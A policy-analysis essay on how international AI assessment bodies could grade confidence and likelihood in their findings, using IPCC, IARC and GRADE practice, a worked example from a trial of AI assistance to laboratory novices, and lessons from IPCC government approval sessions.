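| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors should use these terms only if they have high or very high confidence in the finding. They shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely something is, because the phrase means that the probability is near 50%.

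An AI body could adopt the IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales unchanged. *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, from Canada in Changing Climate, shows a national climate assessment doing this. Getting authors to apply the scales consistently is harder. In the IPCC's fourth assessment, the working group on cutting emissions rated only evidence and agreement, because it thought the other scales didn't suit its disciplines. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed IPCC authors and found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than the others did. A panel of computer scientists, economists and journalists would need some training before using the scales.

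### Grading a hazard and grading the evidence

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, grades only how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer at all. Group 1 agents are carcinogenic to humans, Group 2A agents are "probably" carcinogenic and Group 2B agents "possibly" so, though IARC gives neither word a numerical meaning. Group 3 is for agents that IARC can't classify.

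IARC's grades measure the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not how dangerous it is. In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, the same group as tobacco smoking. It estimated that eating 50 grams a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%, whereas smoking makes lung cancer many times more likely. Newspapers still compared bacon with cigarettes. An AI body that published a list of "proven hazards" should expect similar comparisons, and would need to print the size of each risk beside its grade.

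Medicine has a system called GRADE, in which reviewers estimate the size of an effect and then rate how certain they are of that estimate, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistent results
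- indirect evidence, such as a trial in different people or of a different treatment
- imprecise estimates
- signs that unfavourable results stayed unpublished

Reviewers can also raise the rating, for example if the effect is very large. A guideline panel decides separately how strongly to recommend the treatment. An AI assessment that avoids policy advice could leave that step to governments.

GRADE suits AI trials because it already has a category for indirect evidence, their most common weakness. For example, a well-run trial of last year's model is indirect evidence about this year's. IARC's approach is better when researchers have demonstrated a hazard only in a laboratory and nobody can yet estimate how often it would occur in ordinary use.

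### How people read the words

Calibrated language works only if readers take the words as the authors meant them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability that the authors had in mind in each. One group had no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table of terms. Two other groups saw a range in the sentence itself, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)", with one group shown the IPCC's ranges and the other shown narrower ones.

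When the text gave no ranges, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, although the IPCC means less than 10%. A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70%. Having the table available didn't help much. Only 6% of participants who had it gave a range for "very likely" that fell wholly within the IPCC's, compared with 3% of those who had no guidance.

Printing the ranges beside the words helped more. The median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, and the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell from 53% to 41%. The comparison is imperfect because Budescu and colleagues assigned their first 79 participants only to the two groups without printed ranges. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a double negative, which may explain some of the worst misreadings.

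*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) supports the main result with a much larger study of almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people read the terms as intended without numbers, and 40% did with them. Printing the ranges therefore helps, but most readers still misunderstand the terms.

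Budescu also proposed changing the IPCC's ranges to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from American answers and tested them on British and Australian answers. About 40% of the British and Australian answers matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on this research. Shreekant Gupta told Verma, Howgego and Padma that the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and none had seriously objected. Delegates who spend a week discussing a text with its authors probably understand it better than volunteers in Illinois. But the lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood the terms, since people who misread a probability word usually don't realize it.

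The UN Panel has a further reason to print the numbers beside the terms. Its readers work in at least six languages, and in the international study, including the numbers made the terms' meanings more similar across languages.

### What the two AI bodies do now

Neither AI body grades its findings on a scale like the IPCC's. The UN Panel's members write that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" could mean a chance of one in two or one in ten thousand. The members also use "likely" in its everyday sense, without a probability range.

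The report is clearer about gaps. It lists seven areas, including productivity, jobs, the environment and the AI supply chain, where confident conclusions aren't yet possible. But it doesn't grade the findings outside the list, so a reader can't tell which rest on one experiment and which on dozens.

The report is also vague about disagreement. Readers can't tell which points some members rejected, or how many members rejected them. The disclaimer calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", which presumably should say "unanimous". On elections, the Panel notes that some experts blame AI for interference and others contest this, but it doesn't explain why they disagree.

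The Panel does this better in its economics chapter. It cites a large survey of experts on AI and growth, and explains in a footnote that most of their disagreement was about how the economy would respond to the same technical progress. A finance ministry can conclude that better forecasts of AI capabilities wouldn't settle the argument, but that research on how labour markets absorb AI might.

The Safety Report is similarly mixed. Its first full edition reported that some experts found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. That was honest, but it didn't indicate how many experts held each view. The second edition's outlook to 2030 covers nearly every possible pace of progress without giving probabilities. A printed dissent from an adviser at least identifies who objected.

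### Probabilities for harms that have never happened

A government has to act as if it had an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, even if such estimates are as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. An official who reads that a catastrophe "may" happen and decides to wait has assumed that the probability is low, and nobody can examine that assumption unless the official states it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) and a companion study provide some evidence on how well experts forecast in this area. The paper reports a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI. In the companion study, specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it. In fact, 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without it. The forecasters were far too optimistic about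 both groups. They also expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they may yet be right about that, because the trial was too small to rule out a doubling. Forecasts of disasters decades away deserve less trust than these, which concerned a well-defined experiment that ended within months.

Mastrandrea and colleagues tie the precision of a statement to what the assessors know. Their rules transfer fairly well to AI, although other people might sort these examples differently:

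| What assessors know | What they can state | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| They don't understand the causes or can't measure the quantity | Ratings of evidence and agreement only | Chance of a severe loss of control |
| The direction but not the size | Confidence, where possible | Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory |
| A range | The range, with a probability or confidence level | Doubling time for software tasks |
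| A probability | A likelihood term and its numbers | Whether the best benchmark score will rise within a year |

Under these rules, an assessment shouldn't attach a likelihood term to a severe loss of control. It should still discuss that outcome, because the same guidance encourages authors to cover unlikely outcomes with serious consequences.

Scenarios are one way to convey uncertainty. The UN Panel describes a scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold, while real wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops towards zero once machines do about 80% of tasks. This is useful even to a government that doubts it will happen, because the government can monitor how much work is automated. However, people tend to treat a set of scenarios as equally likely, or to take the middle one as the forecast, so authors should say if they think one is much less plausible than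 the others.

Another option is to report the range of expert judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident. An AI panel could publish these estimates anonymously. Suppose that 30 of 40 members put a risk at 1% and the other 10 put it at 20%. A minister who saw only the median (1%) or the average (5.75%) would not know that a quarter of the panel is seriously worried. Publishing all 40 estimates would show this, though they would still be opinions.

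When assessors have little basis even for a range, they can state what nobody knows, why, and which study would help. The Straits Times reported that at a UN event in September 2026, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. Labelling each claim this way would take a few words and make it harder for readers to treat "we don't know" as "there is no danger".

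### A worked example: novices and dangerous biology

The claim "AI helps novices do dangerous biological work" is too vague to grade, because it doesn't specify which AI, how much help or what work. The trial by Hong and colleagues allows a more precise version.

Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave 77, chosen at random, access to leading AI systems as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions, using a harmless virus for tasks that imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

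Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A higher share of that group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in one model, which estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Multiplying that figure across several tasks could overstate the effect, since the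 same model gives only 1.3 for the whole core sequence.

An assessor could draft the finding on each scale as follows:

| Scale | Draft finding |
|---|---|
| IPCC confidence | AI systems from mid-2025 helped novices get further in this kind of laboratory work: low confidence (limited evidence, medium agreement) |
| IPCC likelihood | No term |
| IARC-style grade | AI is possibly able to help novices do dangerous biological work |
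| GRADE, for the models in the trial | Of 1,000 novices, 14 fewer complete the core tasks with AI (from 50 fewer to 107 more): low certainty |
| GRADE, for models released in 2026 | Same estimate: very low certainty |

The evidence is limited because this is the only large trial of its kind, and earlier laboratory studies were much shorter or had at most ten participants. Agreement is medium because written tests suggest that AI should help much more than it did here. This is a matter of major concern, and the IPCC reserves low-confidence findings for such matters.

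The pooled model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps, which falls in the IPCC's "likely" range. An assessor can report that number as a result of the study, but not as the panel's own judgement. The figure depends on one model that the researchers fitted after seeing the data, and IPCC authors need high confidence before they use the term "likely".

The IARC-style grade is "possibly" because the evidence comes mainly from the written tests, with only weak support from laboratory studies of people. It is the easiest of the five to misuse, since a headline writer would probably drop "possibly".

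The GRADE ratings differ although they rest on the same trial. For the models that participants used, a reviewer might lower the rating by two levels for imprecision, because the interval runs from a large reduction to a large increase. For newer models the evidence is also indirect, as it would be for real attackers, who would have to find their own materials and equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

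Developers have made statements about newer models, but not on the question the 2025 trial tested. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The quoted statement concerns well-resourced actors rather than novices. It is a reason to doubt that the 2025 result still holds, but it doesn't provide a new figure. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published.

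### Giving a finding an expiry condition

Capability findings go out of date quickly, so the report should name the models behind each one and state when readers should stop applying it to current systems. At the start of their trial, Hong and colleagues gave participants OpenAI's GPT-4 series, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet. They added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks.

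The finding could expire at the first of these events:

- a new model clearly beats the tested ones on the biology benchmarks that the researchers used to choose them
- a developer reports that a new model gives novices substantial help, or that it can't rule this out
- another laboratory trial publishes its results
- a year passes after the last session, which was on 22 August 2025

A date alone would be a poor rule for deciding when a finding expires. The paper came out six months after the trial ended, so a six-month limit would have made the finding expire on publication. Benchmark scores alone would also be a poor rule, since this trial showed that strong scores can coexist with little practical benefit. A higher score should therefore prompt a review, but assessors should not assume that the risk has grown in proportion.

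Expiry shouldn't mean deletion. The result remains true of the models that participants used, and later trials will need it for comparison. With the condition attached, the full entry might read:

> Novices using mid-2025 AI systems without safety classifiers got somewhat further in laboratory work similar to building a virus than novices using only the internet (low confidence; limited evidence, medium agreement). In the one large trial, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the core tasks. The trial could not rule out either no benefit or a doubling. This finding expired for current systems on 22 August 2026 at the latest. The effect of newer models on novices is unknown.

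The last sentence matters most to a health ministry. Without it, an official who looked up the finding in late 2026 might take a small effect in old models as reassurance about new ones. The entry could also record how many members would have chosen a different confidence level, and why. For example, a member who gave more weight to the written tests might reasonably have argued for medium confidence.

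## Review, approval and acceptance by governments

The IPCC leaves the confidence level of each finding to its authors, but governments negotiate almost everything else in the summary for policymakers. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" label in March 2023, the chair replied that the authors were responsible for such labels. Delegates approved the sentence only after replacing "global warming" with "global surface temperature", as Saudi Arabia had suggested.

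Governments have no power to approve the wording of either AI report. Supporters of such approval believe that governments accept findings more readily when they have agreed to the wording. The two AI bodies have a short record, but it allows a first test of that belief.

### Four ways to involve governments

| Body | What governments do | Who settles the text | Time for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
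| IPCC | Comment on drafts, then approve the summary line by line | Governments and authors together | One week, or two online |
| IPBES | The same | Governments and authors together | About a week |
| UNSCEAR (radiation) | Supply data and send scientists who review drafts | The committee of those scientists | About a week, once a year |
| Safety Report | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | The Chair | Part of a two-month production lag |
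| UN Panel | Appoint the members and respond after publication | The 40 members | None |

IPCC governments approve the summary but only "accept" the full report, which they don't negotiate line by line. The full Panel can't change a working group's summary once governments have approved it, because every government could attend the approval session (IPCC (2024)). The Panel notes any substantial disagreements and formally accepts the report. IPBES uses a similar procedure. Its members approved the summary of the global biodiversity assessment at a six-day meeting in Paris in 2019.

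The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) involves governments without asking them to approve its findings. The General Assembly set it up in 1955, when fallout from nuclear tests was spreading worldwide. Each of its 31 member states sends a scientist as its representative, usually with advisers. Governments supply data, such as radiation levels in food or patients' doses from scans. Experts draft the technical chapters, and the national delegations examine them at a yearly session in Vienna. The committee then reports to the General Assembly, where states can comment but don't negotiate the science.

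An assessment that needs no government approval vote isn't necessarily fast. The UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR) decided to assess the Fukushima nuclear accident in May 2011, two months after it happened, and published the full study in April 2014. Governments also choose the committee's delegates, some of whom work for national radiation or nuclear agencies, so the committee is less independent of governments than the lack of an approval vote suggests.

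The Safety Report's advisers have less power than UNSCEAR's delegates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues state that the advisers "provided technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition. Governments have even less say over the UN Panel's drafts, because they have no formal chance to comment on them.

### An approval session in Interlaken

The March 2023 session in Interlaken, Switzerland, dealt with the summary of the IPCC's sixth synthesis report. Over 650 people from 135 countries and 121 observer organisations registered, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Delegates at these sessions sit in alphabetical order by country, facing a podium with the authors and the scientists who lead the IPCC. In 1995, the IPCC curtailed observers' right to speak during line-by-line approval, when an American industry group seemed to be helping the Saudi and Kuwaiti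 delegations delay the meeting.

De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes how delegates deal with a sentence:

1. The chair opens the sentence for discussion, and staff show proposed edits as tracked changes.
2. Delegates comment. The authors check each request against the underlying report and suggest wording.
3. If a few delegations still object, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country.
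4. The new wording returns to the full meeting. If nobody asks to speak, the delegates have agreed.
5. If they can't agree, they can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or delete the sentence.

In Interlaken, governments disagreed over a sentence that named carbon dioxide and methane, in brackets, as contributors to warming. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the brackets, while the United States wanted to keep them. New Zealand suggested replacing "and" with "followed by" to show which gas had contributed more. The authors accepted this change. Togo and Niger said it would help countries with limited resources set priorities, but Saudi Arabia and China objected.

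The chair sent the dispute to a huddle. On Tuesday afternoon its members reported a compromise that removed the brackets and gave the exact contribution of each gas in a new footnote. This made the summary more precise, but in a place where fewer people would look. India then asked for the lifetime of each gas as well. An author refused, because scientists don't agree on a single lifetime for carbon dioxide.

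Other changes added information to the main text. The draft gave only the share of historical carbon dioxide emissions from 1990 to 2019. India and five other countries also wanted the earlier share, which matters in arguments about which countries are responsible for climate change. The final text says that 58% of historical emissions occurred before 1990. The authors confirmed that both numbers were accurate.

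The meeting was due to end on Friday but went on until Sunday evening. Many delegates from developing countries had left by Saturday night because they couldn't change their travel plans. One who was still there said, close to tears, that the inclusive process was "not happening". Even in a normal session, only about 120 of the 195 member governments attend and around 40 take an active part, according to Hughes in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a study written for the designers of a panel on drug-resistant infections.

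A week of negotiation would fit into the schedule of an annual AI report, but governments would first need time to read the draft and send comments. If the whole process delayed publication by two months, a capability measure that doubles every four months would grow by a further factor of 1.4 before the report came out.

### Whether approval weakens the findings

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares drafts and final versions of eight summaries from 2007 and 2013–14. All eight grew by between 17% and 53% during government review and approval. The one summary tracked through every stage had 886 changes. IPCC authors made 598 of these before the approval session, after reading governments' written comments, mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The other 288 came during the session and more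 often concerned policy relevance, examples and emphasis.

An AI body could therefore get many of the benefits of government review from one round of written comments. However, Mach and colleagues sorted the changes by purpose themselves, and one of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote that summary, as Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* notes. Someone else could see a change that they counted as making the summary clearer as weakening its claims.

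Governments made the deepest cuts where the text affected their interests. In the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, they reduced a section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233 and removed three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. Governments were then negotiating the Paris Agreement, and several didn't want such groupings in an approved text. Some authors complained afterwards that the document had become a summary by policymakers instead of for them.

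Scientists can also win disputes with governments over a summary's wording. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the references to cumulative carbon emissions in the 2013 summary on physical science. *Changing climate change* reports that the authors had expected resistance and prepared the scientific support for each sentence, and the finding stayed in. In another case, authors threatened to resign when governments were about to delete a paragraph on climate justice, and the delegates reached an agreement with them the next day.

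Newer research complicates the claim that government approval always weakens a report. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and newspapers. It found that the IPCC's summaries lean towards the severe end of the technical evidence, though they stay within the ranges that the IPCC accepts. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* calls this finding very significant and notes that three different models showed a shift in the same direction. But authors and governments produce the summaries together, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the shift. The study is also a working paper, and models trained on similar text may share a bias.

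Both sets of results can be right, because a summary could stress the larger numbers within a range and still leave out a chart that embarrasses particular countries. If governments had to approve AI assessments, material that embarrasses particular countries would probably be most at risk. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. With line-by-line approval, either country could have held up that sentence.

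Authors would still face pressure to compromise if governments were not involved. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that IPCC authors tend to prefer quantified expected outcomes, because they can agree on those, and that this may push extreme possibilities out of the text. The UN Panel faces a similar problem even without governments present, since its 40 members have to agree among themselves. National loyalties may also remain. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias an assessment.

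### Whether approval makes governments own them

The evidence for ownership is better among governments that take an active part in review and approval. Hughes reports that officials learn the science when they comment on drafts, and that their ministries often have to agree on a common position before the session. Much of this happens before approval begins. A government that sends no comments and leaves the session early gets little of this benefit, even though it formally approves the same text.

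Approval can also be useful outside the negotiations. Campaigners have used IPCC summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, where it helps to show that the government being sued agreed to the text. They could not show that a government had agreed to the text of an AI report.

A government can approve a text without endorsing all its findings. After the 2018 session on the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States asked the panel to record that U.S. approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate summit that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

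### How states have treated the AI bodies

States agreed by consensus to create the UN Panel, but the United States called a vote on its membership in February 2026. The General Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states didn't vote, so the votes in favour came from 61% of the membership.

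The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", which is an objection to the UN working on AI at all. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated.

China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue and reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Uruguay, speaking for China and the bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

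The Safety Report has a similar pattern of support. The United States backed the previous edition but, as Bengio confirmed, declined to back the 2026 edition. China and Ireland each nominated an adviser to it, even though Ireland had published a dissent from the negative tone of the 2024 interim report. Printing the objection may have helped keep Ireland involved, though one case is weak evidence.

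These votes and nominations count against the claim that governments must approve a text before they will support the body that writes it. The developing countries are the best test, because they supported the Panel after failing in the negotiations to secure a channel through which governments could guide it. Wealthier countries firmly opposed the channel, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

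Letting governments approve the reports might not have won over the United States either. A say in the wording wouldn't have resolved its complaint about the UN's mandate, and it had just left the IPCC, where it had such a say. If the AI reports had required consensus, as the IPCC's do, a US objection could have delayed them or led to passages being removed.

Supporting a new panel commits a government to very little. No state has yet had to accept a finding about AI that would cost it money or limit its companies, so the claim that government approval makes findings binding in a negotiation is still untested for AI. The history of climate assessments gives the claim some support.

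### Endorsement and use

A government can use a report without endorsing it, and endorsement does not guarantee use. It is useful to distinguish between officials passing a report on, citing it in support of a policy, and making a different decision because of it.

Australia's industry department publishes summaries of the Safety Report and its Key Updates on its website. The National reported that the UN Panel's July report went to all 193 member states.

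In June 2025 an expert group convened by California's governor cited the Safety Report in its own report on frontier AI. That September the state passed a law on frontier developers that drew on the group's advice. California had no vote on the Safety Report's text, and the federal government later declined to back the next edition. Rishi Bommasani, one of the group's lead writers, has also written for the Safety Report, so its findings may have reached the state more through shared experts than through endorsement.

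The third kind is hard to document for either AI body. The California group cited many sources and might have given the same advice without this one. Before each of its Co-Chairs' updates to the General Assembly, the UN Panel could ask states which findings they had used and what they would have decided without them. Governments would probably exaggerate a little, but specific answers would be more informative than a count of downloads or supportive speeches.

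### A two-thirds vote with dissenting footnotes

Morse and colleagues' proposal for the UN Panel would involve governments without giving each of them a veto. An elected council of 40 states would review the experts' annual report, and any member could add a footnote of dissent. The council would need a two-thirds majority to change the experts' wording, or to approve the report if consensus failed. Morse and colleagues argued that a yearly report leaves too little time for the IPCC's consensus procedure.

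Two-thirds of 40 is 27 votes, so one state couldn't block a report, but 14 could. The Oxford rule for amendments is more worrying, because it would let 27 states overrule the experts on a point of science. At the IPCC, governments can't normally change a statement without the authors' consent. If the council mirrored the UN's membership, the bloc of 134 developing countries would hold about 28 seats, enough to rewrite a passage without any other state's support. The bloc is far too diverse to vote together on most technical questions, but it might on a subject such as access to computing power.

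The council would also meet only three times a year. A report that missed one meeting could wait about four months for the next.

The footnotes would be useful even if states could not make amendments. The UN Panel could give states three weeks to submit short objections, then publish them in an annex with replies from its members. Every state could put its view on record, including the 153 without a seat on the council. If all 193 states wrote 100 words each, the annex would contain 19,300 words, but far fewer would probably submit objections.

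### Safeguards in place of approval

A panel that publishes without governments' approval needs other ways to show that it is fair. The UK made this point after the February vote, when its representative urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The July report doesn't contain these procedures.

**Conflicts of interest.** The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. Authors and leaders disclose their interests, and anyone with a conflict they can't resolve is excluded. Morse and colleagues proposed barring people who work for governments or companies, or earn significant consulting fees from them, from the main expert committee, but allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The UN Panel requires disclosure but doesn't bar people with these ties. Four of its 40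 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke.

UN rules require the Panel's members to refuse instructions from governments or anyone else. This doesn't fully prevent conflicts of interest, because a member employed by a company can usually tell without instruction which findings would hurt it. Excluding everyone from industry would remove knowledge that the Panel needs. A more practical rule would bar members from drafting or deciding on passages about their employer or its close competitors, and would require each recusal to be published.

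Such a record could also protect members from unfair suspicion. Ukraine's representative objected to the Russian expert partly because of his links to a state-owned bank, without naming the bank. The July report's poorly sourced passage on AI health assistants favours one from Sber, a state-controlled Russian bank. There is no evidence that he contributed to that passage, but readers can't check who wrote it.

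**Staff and funding.** According to Oweke, states had not wanted the UN's digital technology office to be responsible for supporting the Panel, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and money in this area. That office now coordinates the secretariat. The three people who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content, which is a sensible protection. The July report also lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, but does not explain what they did or who they answered to on content. The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The Panel should also publish how much each donor gives, since one that pays most of the costs could have far more influence than one that pays a tenth.

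The Panel has members from all five UN regional groups, but not in proportion to the number of states in each. Going by the nationalities in the July report, 15 of the 40 members (37.5%) come from the group of Western European and other states, which has about 15% of UN member states. Eight (20%) are African, although Africa has 28% of UN member states. Some imbalance is hard to avoid because rich countries employ more AI researchers. Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work or whose problems they study.

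**Comments and replies.** The IPCC publishes the review comments on its reports with the authors' responses, so critics can see why the authors rejected an argument. The Safety Report names its reviewers, but readers can't see what most of them objected to. If the UN Panel received 2,000 comments and spent ten minutes replying to each, the work would take just over eight hours per member. The members could publish the replies a few weeks after the report to avoid delaying it.

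**Corrections.** Under the procedure the IPCC introduced after the glacier error, anyone can report a suspected mistake. The responsible scientists first decide whether the text was wrong given the evidence at the time, because a finding that newer research has superseded is not an error. An AI panel needs this distinction even more, since many of its accurate figures will be out of date within months. It could keep one public list of mistakes and another of findings that no longer apply to current systems. The UN Panel's summary overstates the tenfold speed-up in materials discovery, so that claim would go on the first list. The spring 2026 benchmark scores would go on the second.
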